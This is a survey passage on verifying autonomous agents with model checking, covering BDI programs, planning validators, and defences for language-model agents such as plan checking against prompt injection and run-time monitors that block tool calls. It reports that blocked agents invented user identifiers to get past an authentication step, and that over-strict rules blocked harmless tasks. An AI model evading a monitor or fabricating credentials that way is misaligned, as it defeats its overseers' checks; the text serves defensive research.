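In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues automatically translate AgentSpeak programs into SPIN's language. Lists of beliefs, events and messages become channels, which SPIN normally uses for communication between processes, and the body of each plan becomes a procedure. Because SPIN needs a finite model, the user must limit how many beliefs, waiting events, messages and active plans an agent can have. If an agent exceeds a limit, an assertion fails and the check stops, so a limit that is too low does not silently hide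 part of the agent's behaviour.

### Running the agent's own program

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presents a Java toolkit for writing interpreters for BDI languages. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and the model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent in one. This avoids the work of writing a separate translator for every language and the errors each translator could introduce. The toolkit and AJPF together form the MCAPL framework.

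AJPF builds on a later version of Java PathFinder, which executes Java programs directly. When something could happen in more than one way, such as a message arriving or not, it saves the current state, follows one possibility and later returns to try the others. AJPF therefore checks the code that the agent runs, provided the deployed agent uses the same interpreter.

The property language is LTL without the operator X, plus operators for the agent's data structures. B(a, f) means that agent a believes f, and I(a, f) means that a has the goal f and has selected a plan for it. A(a, f) means that the last action to change the environment was a doing f. For example, a requirement for an unmanned aircraft is

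G(B(exec, taxying) → B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven)),

where "exec" is the program that controls the aircraft. It must never believe that it is taxiing unless it also believes that it has clearance to taxi.

Running real code is slow. Dennis and colleagues compared three methods on a program for two robots that collect and burn rubbish on a 5 × 5 grid, using the same property each time:

| Method | States | Time |
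|---|---|---|
| translation to SPIN | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| translation to Java, checked by Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

The two Java results are only roughly comparable, because Java PathFinder had changed in the meantime. But SPIN is clearly much faster, even though it explored fourteen times as many states as AJPF. AJPF has to execute many low-level Java instructions for every transition.

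AJPF explores fewer states because it normally records a state only at the end of a reasoning cycle. In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues report that this and similar optimisations reduced the number of states from 11,080 to 11 and the time from seven minutes to four seconds on a small example in which an agent picks up a block. However, AJPF can miss a violation that appears and disappears within a single cycle.

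AJPF can also build the transition system once and pass it to a faster tool. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) tried this on a program that coordinates four satellites. For the most complex of their six properties, AJPF took 8 minutes 51 seconds to build the model and SPIN took 22 seconds to check it. AJPF could not check this property by itself, because it ran out of stack memory while building the automaton for the formula.

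They also exported models to PRISM to calculate probabilities. In one model, an aircraft's radar detected a possible collision 90 per cent of the time, and PRISM confirmed that the aircraft took evasive action with probability 0.9. This probability fell to 0.3 in a more complex model, where the aircraft might instead be landing or changing its heading as instructed. The agent's program contained no probabilities, so these results depend entirely on the figures in the environment model.

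### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The most detailed of these case studies is *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues. They used Gwendolen to write the program that controls a simulated unmanned aircraft, and formulated 23 properties. Some came from the British Rules of the Air and others from interviews about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot even where no rule requires it.

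The researchers made some generous assumptions when they translated the rules into logic. One rule requires an aircraft that meets another head-on to turn right. The corresponding property requires only that if the program believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes that the aircraft is in its "emergency avoid" phase. A separate route planner handles the right turn, and the researchers assumed that this planner was correct. They used the same formula for two other rules about avoiding collisions.

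AJPF found an error that flight simulation had missed. The program received a fuel reading at three points in a flight but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different beliefs about its fuel and approve a route for which it did not have enough. The error had no effect in simulation because the simulated aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. AJPF reported the violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. After the researchers added the missing deletion, AJPF took almost two hours and 365 states to confirm that the property held.

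Another rule requires staying at least 500 feet from other aircraft. A model made up only of sensor messages cannot express this, so Webster and colleagues added positions, speeds and headings to the environment. They then checked an encounter with one oncoming aircraft for every sensor range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre.

At the longest range, the model gave a minimum separation of 1,129 feet, but the flight simulator gave 820. One reason was that the model's aircraft changed heading instantly. With a realistic turning rate, the rule still held at every range, and the model's minimum separation fell to 929 feet, which was still 109 feet more than the simulator's. That difference did not change the result here, but it could have if the margin had been smaller.

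More detail in a model can also make a check less general. If a simple sensor reports either "intruder" or "no intruder", the model checker tries both, but in a detailed model of one encounter it checks only the reports that encounter produces.

### Checking decisions instead of outcomes

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) argue that the main thing to verify is that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They check G B(agent, ¬bad), which means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, instead of G ¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. For the crossing robot, the requirement is that it never chooses to drive when it believes this will cause a collision, rather than that it never collides.

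The position of the negation in such a property matters. G B(agent, ¬bad) requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, whereas G ¬B(agent, bad) only requires it never to believe that something bad is happening. A robot that has no belief about the person because its camera has failed satisfies the second but not the first. The 500-feet check used the second form, so it relied on the environment model to alert the program whenever the separation became unsafe.

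Checking beliefs removes the need to model the physical world. Each time the agent acts, the environment supplies an arbitrary combination of sensor reports and messages, and the model checker tries every combination the user allows. The crossing robot would have twelve combinations, one for each state, and the checker would also try impossible sequences of them, such as a jump from the dock to the ward. Any property that holds for all these sequences also holds for the ones that can occur.

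In such an environment, the robot cannot be sure of achieving anything, because it may never receive a report that it has arrived. The user therefore has to add assumptions to the formula. In one example, Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to show that a rescue robot on a 3 × 3 grid visits every square unless it believes it has seen a human. A theorem prover then showed that the robot really finds the human if its sensors and motors work correctly and the human stays still. Without the last assumption, the proof fails, since the human could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

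They also applied the method to a satellite control program that engineers had already tested in simulation and on hardware in a laboratory. The satellite had to take up a position in a formation, and each of its three thrusters had a spare fuel line:

| Assumptions | Result | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| planning and moves succeed, no thruster breaks | it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
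| planning succeeds, any thruster may break | it eventually believes this, or believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| planning, moves and repairs succeed, only one thruster may break | it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min |

The analysis revealed several cases that the program did not handle and that earlier tests had missed. For example, a thruster could report a new fault just after a successful repair, or after the satellite had abandoned the manoeuvre. The researchers added plans for these cases.

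They could not extend the third result to all three thrusters, because the extra assumptions made the formula's automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. Moving assumptions from the model into the formula makes them visible, but it also makes the automaton larger.

A robot with false beliefs can satisfy the property and still hit somebody. Dennis and colleagues accept this and say that their guarantees are about the system's decisions, not its effects. They give two reasons for checking decisions anyway. First, nobody can model the real world completely, and a check that appears to cover it relies on assumptions in the model that users may never notice. Second, the agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, so regulators want to know whether it would make the same decisions as a person with the same information, and engineers can analyse the sensors and control system separately.

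This is a good defence of the method as one part of a safety argument. It also helps investigators tell a bad decision from a bad sensor after an accident. But the crossing robot with the unreliable camera follows its rule perfectly and still sometimes hits somebody, so the sensors need a separate analysis, which may be the harder part.

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) studied vehicles that drive in convoy, each controlled by its own agent. Checking the agents' code did not scale to the whole convoy, and a model of the convoy left out the details of each agent's decisions. They therefore combined the two, checking the agents' code and using the model to verify the convoy.

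Another way to reduce the computation needed is to restrict the language. In 2023, Yi Yang and Tom Holvoet introduced vGOAL, a language based on GOAL that makes it practical to generate an agent's transition system automatically. Standard model checkers can then check this system against CTL or PCTL formulas. As with models exported from AJPF, the result is reliable only if the translation is correct.

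### Checking plans and planning models

Remote Agent also had a planner, and a correct executive can still carry out a bad plan. The simplest safeguard is to validate each plan before using it. For a STRIPS plan, a validator simulates the actions in order, confirming each precondition, and then checks that the goal holds at the end. This takes time proportional to the length of the plan, whereas finding the plan is PSPACE-complete.

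Validation is harder when actions overlap in time or continuously change quantities such as a battery's charge. VAL, a validator by Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox, handles such plans and has been used to check plans in the International Planning Competition. Validators can contain errors too, so in 2018 Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich published one for classical planning with a machine-checked proof that it is correct.

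Some planners build plans by breaking large tasks into smaller ones according to given methods. Validating such a plan also means checking that the methods could have produced its sequence of actions. Gregor Behnke, Daniel Höller and Susanne Biundo proved in 2015 that this problem is NP-complete.

If a planner reports that no plan exists, there is no plan to simulate as a check. In 2017 Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert proposed that planners supply certificates for this answer. The simplest kind is an inductive invariant that excludes the goal, like those IC3 finds.

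All these checks take the planner's domain model, its description of the available actions, as given. If that model omits the rule that the robot must close the barrier first, a validator will accept a plan in which the robot drives through without closing it. Checking the domain model means determining whether it allows any plan that violates a requirement. In 1998 John Penix, Charles Pecheur and Klaus Havelund tried this with several model checkers on models written for Remote Agent's planner. In 2005 Margaret Smith, Gerard Holzmann and colleagues used SPIN to look for undesirable plans that a spacecraft's domain model would allow.

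Such a search can raise false alarms. Suppose the robot cannot reverse and can operate the barrier only from the dock, and its goal is to be at the ward with the barrier closed. A model checker that tests G(crossing → closed) will report a run in which the robot enters the crossing with the barrier open. But after that the robot can never close the barrier, so this run cannot be part of any plan that reaches the goal. Anas Shrinah and Kerstin Eder pointed out this problem in 2020 and proposed accepting a counterexample only if it also reaches the goal. For the robot, the property to check becomes

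F(ward ∧ closed) → G(crossing → closed).

This version is true, but it applies only to this goal. If the hospital changes the goal to reaching the ward with the barrier in any position, the dangerous run becomes a valid plan.

A planner can also use a model checker to find its plans. In 2021, Hadrien Bride, Jin Song Dong and colleagues published GRAVITAS, which finds plans with a model checker called PAT, and demonstrated it on a simulated survey by an underwater vehicle. Every plan GRAVITAS finds is correct according to its model. But running the same model checker on the finished plan would add little assurance, because any mistake in the model would affect both steps.

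### Evidence for certification

An aircraft needs a regulator's approval to fly in ordinary civil airspace. Webster and colleagues cite British guidance that an unmanned aircraft must be as safe as a manned one, behave equivalently, and require no special treatment from air traffic control or other airspace users. They propose submitting model checking results together with simulations, so that the simulations can test the model's assumptions. Their study was a proof of concept, and the aircraft existed only in simulation.

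Regulators in the United States and Europe accept the standard DO-178C for airborne software. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows a developer to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property could be false, and the developer must justify every assumption. Some tests on the actual hardware are still necessary. Under these rules, a proof about an agent's beliefs could support a claim about its decisions, but the claim that its sensors are accurate would need separate evidence.

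The developer may also have to qualify the verification tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for regulators to trust its results. Dennis and colleagues warn that this can be very expensive. If AJPF builds a model and SPIN checks it, the developer may have to qualify each tool and then the combination.

Standards for robots rely less on proof. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, reduce the risks and check the result by methods such as inspection, practical tests, measurement and examination of the software. Model checking could help with examining the software, but the standard does not require it. IEC 61508, a more general standard on the safety of electronic and programmable systems, recommends formal methods for software whose failure would be most serious.

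UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. A model checking result can be evidence for one of those claims. The developer must keep checking after deployment whether the argument's assumptions still hold. For the crossing robot, the hospital would have to record how often people climb over the closed barrier, because the proof of the barrier rule assumes that nobody does.

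## Agents built on language models, since 2022

Agents built on language models lack the fixed list of plans that a model checker can work through case by case in a BDI agent program. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. To turn it into an agent, a developer puts it in a loop. The model produces text, and a surrounding program checks the text for a tool call, such as a request to search a database or send an email. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text for the next round. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues described a widely copied version of this loop, ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

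Suppose the hospital lets such a language model drive the crossing robot and tells it, "Take the medicine to the ward, and stay out of the crossing until the barrier is closed." Model checking needs a transition relation, a list of actions and a formula, and the hospital now has none of them. The language model's next action depends on all the text so far. If the text can hold 100,000 word pieces, each chosen from 100,000 different ones, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. COOL-MC tries the states of a small model one by one, but there are far too many texts for that. The hospital can't list all the actions either, because an agent that can run commands on a computer has infinitely many to choose from, and nobody has written down what each of them does. The requirement is a sentence, which can stand for several different formulas.

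Most researchers have the language model write something more tractable, such as a program or a set of formulas, and apply the older methods to that. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of this kind and graded the evidence on a scale from High to Very Low. Of the nine main claims, two were graded Moderate and seven Very Low, a grade that means further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. The review is itself limited because one person did the original screening, and a repeat search found ten eligible studies that the review had missed.

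### Checking a plan before it runs

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most complete examples. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other reads untrusted text and extracts facts from it, such as an address, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where every value came from, and checks each tool call just before making it.

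CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before the first call:

1. **Parse the plan.** A program splits the Python code into tool calls, other computations, branches and loops.
2. **Build a transition system.** Each point in the code becomes a state. A branch can go either way, whatever its condition, and a loop can repeat or end after each round.
3. **Label the states.** The labels record which tool the plan is calling, which tools it has already called, and whether each argument comes from a trusted source. A value computed from several others is only as trusted as the least trusted of them.
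4. **Check the rules.** The model checker nuXmv tests CTL formulas on the transition system.
5. **Repair.** If a formula fails, the system turns the counterexample into written feedback and asks the first model to revise the plan. This continues until the plan passes or a limit on attempts runs out.

In one example, the plan reads a chat channel, has the second model extract Bob's email address from the messages, and sends a message to that address. The transition system has five states in a line: the start, the three calls and the end. The rule AG(send → recipient-trusted) fails at the third call because the address came from text that other people wrote. The warning is reasonable, since an attacker could have planted a false address, but the plan may also be what the user wanted.

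CTL can also express rules about order and about what must eventually happen, which CaMeL's checks of single calls cannot. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an agent that investigates security alerts and can isolate a computer from the network. Four of them were:

| Rule | Formula | Plan that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| confirm the computer before isolating it | A(¬isolate U confirmed) | isolates first |
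| do not isolate immediately after scanning attachments | AG(scan → AX ¬isolate) | scans, then isolates |
| resolve or escalate every ticket | AG(ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) | opens a ticket and stops |
| isolation must take place | AF isolate | never isolates |

They wrote one unsafe plan for each of the seven rules. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because they had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT also caught all four bad plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in response to requests designed to mislead it.

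A broader test used 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The test included no attacks, and plan repair was almost entirely switched off. Both systems allowed a working plan on 42 tasks, and only one did on another 16. Both blocked the plan on 17 tasks, or about one harmless request in six. On the other 22, the plan did not do what the user had asked. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security rules for calls with side effects. The other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file.

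The simplification in step 2 adds runs that the real plan cannot produce. Like the abstractions of the crossing model, it is safe for rules such as AG(send → recipient-trusted) but not for formulas that require something to be possible. CaMeLoT can also derive such formulas from the user's request, for example that the agent can still change a password after reviewing transactions. That formula may be true in the model only because of a branch whose condition never holds. If a loop may always repeat, the model also has a run that never leaves the loop. An AF formula about what comes after the loop will then fail unless the checker assumes that loops end, just as F ward failed until the hospital assumed that people leave the crossing.

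The method works only because CaMeL requires a complete program before the agent starts. A ReAct agent chooses each action after receiving the previous result, so it never has a complete plan to check.

Other systems get their finite model from a developer's workflow or a plan written in prose. AgentProof, which Dantas and colleagues include in their review, reads the graph of steps a developer has defined in a workflow framework. Of 18 such workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent broke a rule requiring human approval. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) describes a system in which a language model translates a prose plan into a transition system and an LTL formula, and the model checker NuSMV then checks one against the other. With GPT-5 as the translator, the verdicts scored 96.3 per cent on F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.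 But Dantas and colleagues point out that nobody verified that the transition systems matched the plans. They also found that existing systems check plans of about 5 to 30 actions, whereas a long programming task can take hundreds.

### Language models against classical planners

Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the possible actions, much as STRIPS does, and another lists the objects, the start state and the goal.

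Early language models could hardly solve such problems at all. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, showed how quickly this changed, and an updated version of their study includes a model from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and gave the models the PDDL files but no tools. A validator checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second test, random strings replaced all the names, which makes no difference to a classical planner:

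| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (a 2023 winner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals don't show how much results varied between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in Childsnack, where Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In the world of toy blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the unstack-and-rebuild method from Bylander's polynomial example, so a high score there does not conflict with the PSPACE-completeness of planning in general.

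In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the domains even with random names, so its training data may have helped there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were randomised, which suggests that it was not just recalling familiar problems.

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, whereas the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. Language models also do not guarantee that their plans are valid or that they will find a plan if one exists, and adding a validator solves only the first problem.

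*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluates four models on fifty tasks described in prose, ten of them unsolvable. The models recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and called a solvable task unsolvable once in 1,440. An agent built on one of these models would probably start acting even if its requirements conflicted. All four were older models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each), so newer ones would probably score higher.

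The same models did worse when they chose one action at a time and an impossible action ended the attempt. The best agent solved 16 of the 40 solvable tasks this way, while the best combination of model and method solved 31 when it wrote the whole plan in advance. Acting step by step should not have been harder, because the agents could look up the task, work out a full plan and then carry it out. But they checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. Adding a second copy of the model to review each action did not help, because the reviewer could not look up the state and its objections used up the agent's limited number of calls.

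### Letting a classical planner do the search

A language model can also write the PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes the PDDL domain and problem files from a prose description, using tools that check the syntax, run the planner Fast Downward and report why it failed. Another model compares the resulting plan with the original description. In a domain about moving rings between pegs, it can flag a plan that removes a ring from underneath another.

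With DeepSeek v4 Flash, this agent produced working plans for 95 of 106 problems. The same model solved 79 when it wrote the plans directly and at most 48 with earlier methods of generating PDDL. Without the comparison between plan and description, the agent solved 73. The results depend heavily on the model, and with Llama 4 Scout the agent solved none.

A simulator that the agent could not access checked whether each plan worked. A hospital would not have such a simulator. If the PDDL misstates the task, the planner will return a correct plan for the wrong problem. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, given no examples, wrote PDDL problems with valid syntax 96.1 per cent of the time but described the right task only 24.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34.2 per cent for the best fine-tuned model. They rate the certainty of these figures as Very Low because the figures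 come from a single benchmark. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, where GPT-4.1 mini wrote planning problems involving time or quantities. With one worked example in the prompt, 73 per cent of its answers passed every automatic check, including the planner, the plan validator and a language model acting as critic. Only 7 per cent matched the reference file. A mismatch is not always an error, because a task can have several good descriptions. But when Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs, they agreed with the critic on only 13. It had accepted three unfaithful descriptions and rejected eight faithful ones. They report the same general pattern for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

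Translation works much better in a narrow setting. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) asked six models to translate only the goals of video game testers, and each model was right more than 92 per cent of the time.

### Turning written rules into formulas

Rules for an agent raise the same problem. The hospital's instruction to stay out of the crossing until the barrier is closed has at least two plausible translations, which disagree about simple runs:

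| Formula | The robot stays at the dock and never closes the barrier | The robot closes the barrier, opens it again and then crosses |
|---|---|---|
| (¬crossing) U closed | violated | satisfied |
| G(crossing → closed) | satisfied | violated |

Both formulas are well formed, so a syntax check cannot distinguish them. The first follows the wording more closely, but the second is probably what the hospital means. Dantas and colleagues found that language models produce valid syntax more than 90 per cent of the time when translating prose into temporal logic, one of the two claims they grade as Moderate. No study in their review showed a semantic error rate below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks.

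A validity check can reveal such ambiguities. Two translations φ and ψ mean the same thing exactly when φ ↔ ψ is valid. If it is not, the solver returns a run on which they differ, such as one of the two in the table, and a person can decide whether that run should be allowed. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a similar comparison for tests of tool-using agents. The solver Z3 looks for a run of limited length on which a set of compliance checks conflicts with a model of what a policy document permits. If Z3 finds none, the checks and the model agree up to that length, but both may still contain the same misreading of the policy.

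CaMeLoT reduces the risk of malformed rules by having the language model choose from ten templates, such as "b only after a", which ordinary code turns into CTL formulas. All 182 formulas produced this way were syntactically valid, compared with 182 of 655 when GPT-4.1 nano wrote CTL directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one syntax error in 494 formulas, so the templates do little to improve stronger models' syntax. Choosing the right template and tools is harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required side effects in 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks.

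A rule can also translate a policy faithfully and still be useless. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn customer-service policies into rules that block tool calls. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so an agent that obeyed it could never call any tool. Another rule required the user's confirmation before the agent could even look up a flight's status.

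The system checked each candidate rule against the list of tools and their arguments, which required no solver. As a result, it repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the rules for an airline and 13 per cent of those for a shop. It also replayed the rules on recordings of successful conversations, which exposed a rule that would have refused 96 per cent of the calls to one tool.

A solver can find some of these faults from the formulas alone. For a rule of the form G(p → q), it tests whether F p is satisfiable together with all the rules. If not, p can never happen and the rule is vacuous, meaning that it holds only because its condition never arises. In the authentication example, p is "the agent calls a tool", and the solver can detect the fault if the formulas also state that only a lookup can authenticate the user. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that about a fifth of formulas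 were trivially true in this way in the first checks of new hardware designs.

Contradictory rules are more dangerous when an agent uses them to draw conclusions. *ATA* (2025) presents an agent that applies formalised terms and conditions. To prove that Alice is covered, the solver shows that the rules and the statement "Alice is not covered" are unsatisfiable together. It can also list the rules used in the proof for a person to review. But if the rules contradict each other, they are unsatisfiable with any statement, so the same method proves both that Alice is covered and that she is not. Testing both a claim and its negation can expose the contradiction. In an example from *Sequent-Prover* (2026), with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, a small language model ran both tests, found both unsatisfiable, and confirmed with one more query that the rules were inconsistent.

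### Blocking actions at run time

When nobody can check the agent in advance, a program can check each tool call before carrying it out, much as a shield does for a learned policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which adds the proposed call to the history and uses a solver to test whether the result still obeys the rules. If it does not, the language model must generate a different call. On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of conversations that followed the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5.

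Blocking can also leave an agent unable to finish its work. Dantas and colleagues tested two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on similar customer-service tasks. The monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. When blocked, the agents tried other routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication step. The certainty of this result is Very Low because it comes from a single unreplicated study. Agent-C's better results suggest that such failures are avoidable and may depend on how capable the model is and on what happens after a block.

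### Could anyone prove such an agent safe in advance?

Some researchers want guarantees about the whole AI system, not just about one plan or one call. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed Guaranteed Safe AI. In this approach, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can also establish an upper limit on the probability of harm. This is model checking or theorem proving on a much larger scale, and it could apply to a language model directly or to a simpler controller that the language model designs.

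Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that existing models of the physical world and measurements of its current state are not detailed enough to give strong guarantees about what a powerful AI would do in it. For an agent that talks to people, the world model would also have to cover how they respond.

Supporters can reply that a world model need not predict what will happen, as long as it includes everything that might. The crossing robot's model, for instance, does not predict whether the person will enter. But each possibility added to the model makes it harder to prove that the agent is safe. If people can climb over the barrier at any moment, a robot can be proved safe only if it never enters the crossing. The proposal therefore needs models that include everything that might happen but still allow useful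 behaviour to be proved safe. Such models seem realistic for an agent whose tools have well-defined effects, like one that transfers money between accounts, but are much harder to imagine for an agent that gives medical advice or runs a company.

A different objection comes from computability theory. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied a similar argument to harmful AI. For any program M, one can build a new program that runs M and then, if M halts, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that could always recognise harmful programs would solve the halting problem.

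The argument is correct, but it rules out only a verifier that gives the right answer for every program. A verifier may instead reject any program it cannot prove safe. It will reject some safe programs, but developers can write their systems so that the proof succeeds. Gabriel Melo and colleagues proposed a version of this approach in 2025. They accepted that alignment with human requirements is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems, and proposed building systems from components already proved to be aligned, with a guarantee that the system always halts. CaMeL applies the same principle on a small scale. Its restricted Python excludes arbitrary loops, so a finite model can be extracted from any plan the interpreter accepts.

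A language model that reads text of limited length and rounds its numbers has finitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm could in principle try them all. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to the model on its own, but it becomes relevant when an agent has tools with unlimited memory. Without such tools, there are still far too many inputs to try, and the basic verification question is NP-complete even for simple networks. The practical obstacles are the size of the network and the lack of a formula that defines "harmful".

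### What cheap proofs change

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labour. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code, took about 20 person-years. In 2026 the labour required fell sharply because AI systems became able to write long machine-checked proofs. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for instance, came with proofs that Lean can check. Tools for verifying programs had also improved. Dantas and colleagues cite DafnyPro, which uses a language model to complete proofs about programs and succeeded on 86 per cent of a standard benchmark, though they rate this evidence as Very Low.

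This makes it much more practical to verify the ordinary software around a language model, such as the interpreter that runs its plans or the gate that blocks its tool calls. Every guarantee about the agent depends on that software being correct. It also strengthens the case for George Necula's 1997 proposal that a supplier attach a safety proof to a program, so that the recipient only has to check the proof. An agent could attach such a proof to the code it writes. The recipient would not need to trust the agent, because a small proof checker would reject any faulty proof.

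Machine-written proofs could also support the reply to Rice's theorem. Developers have often avoided languages and designs that require proofs because writing the proofs took too long. If a machine writes them, the requirement takes developers much less time to meet, and they can use invariants that cover any number of components instead of checking a few small cases.

Some limits on proofs apply even to a perfect prover. Planning from a compact description is PSPACE-complete, so unless NP equals PSPACE, some unsolvable planning problems have no proof of unsolvability that is both short and quick to check. There is also no known compact reason why a particular network with billions of parameters always behaves safely. If its safety depends on countless details of its training, a proof may have to cover them one by one.

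Making proofs easier to produce also does not determine which statement should be proved. A prover can show that D → G(crossing → closed) is valid, but not that D describes the hospital or that the formula matches what the staff meant. If a language model writes both the requirement and the proof, the proof can pass the checker even though the requirement is too weak, or the rules contradict each other and so imply anything. People therefore still have to review the definitions, the assumptions and the final statement, though they no longer need to read the proof.
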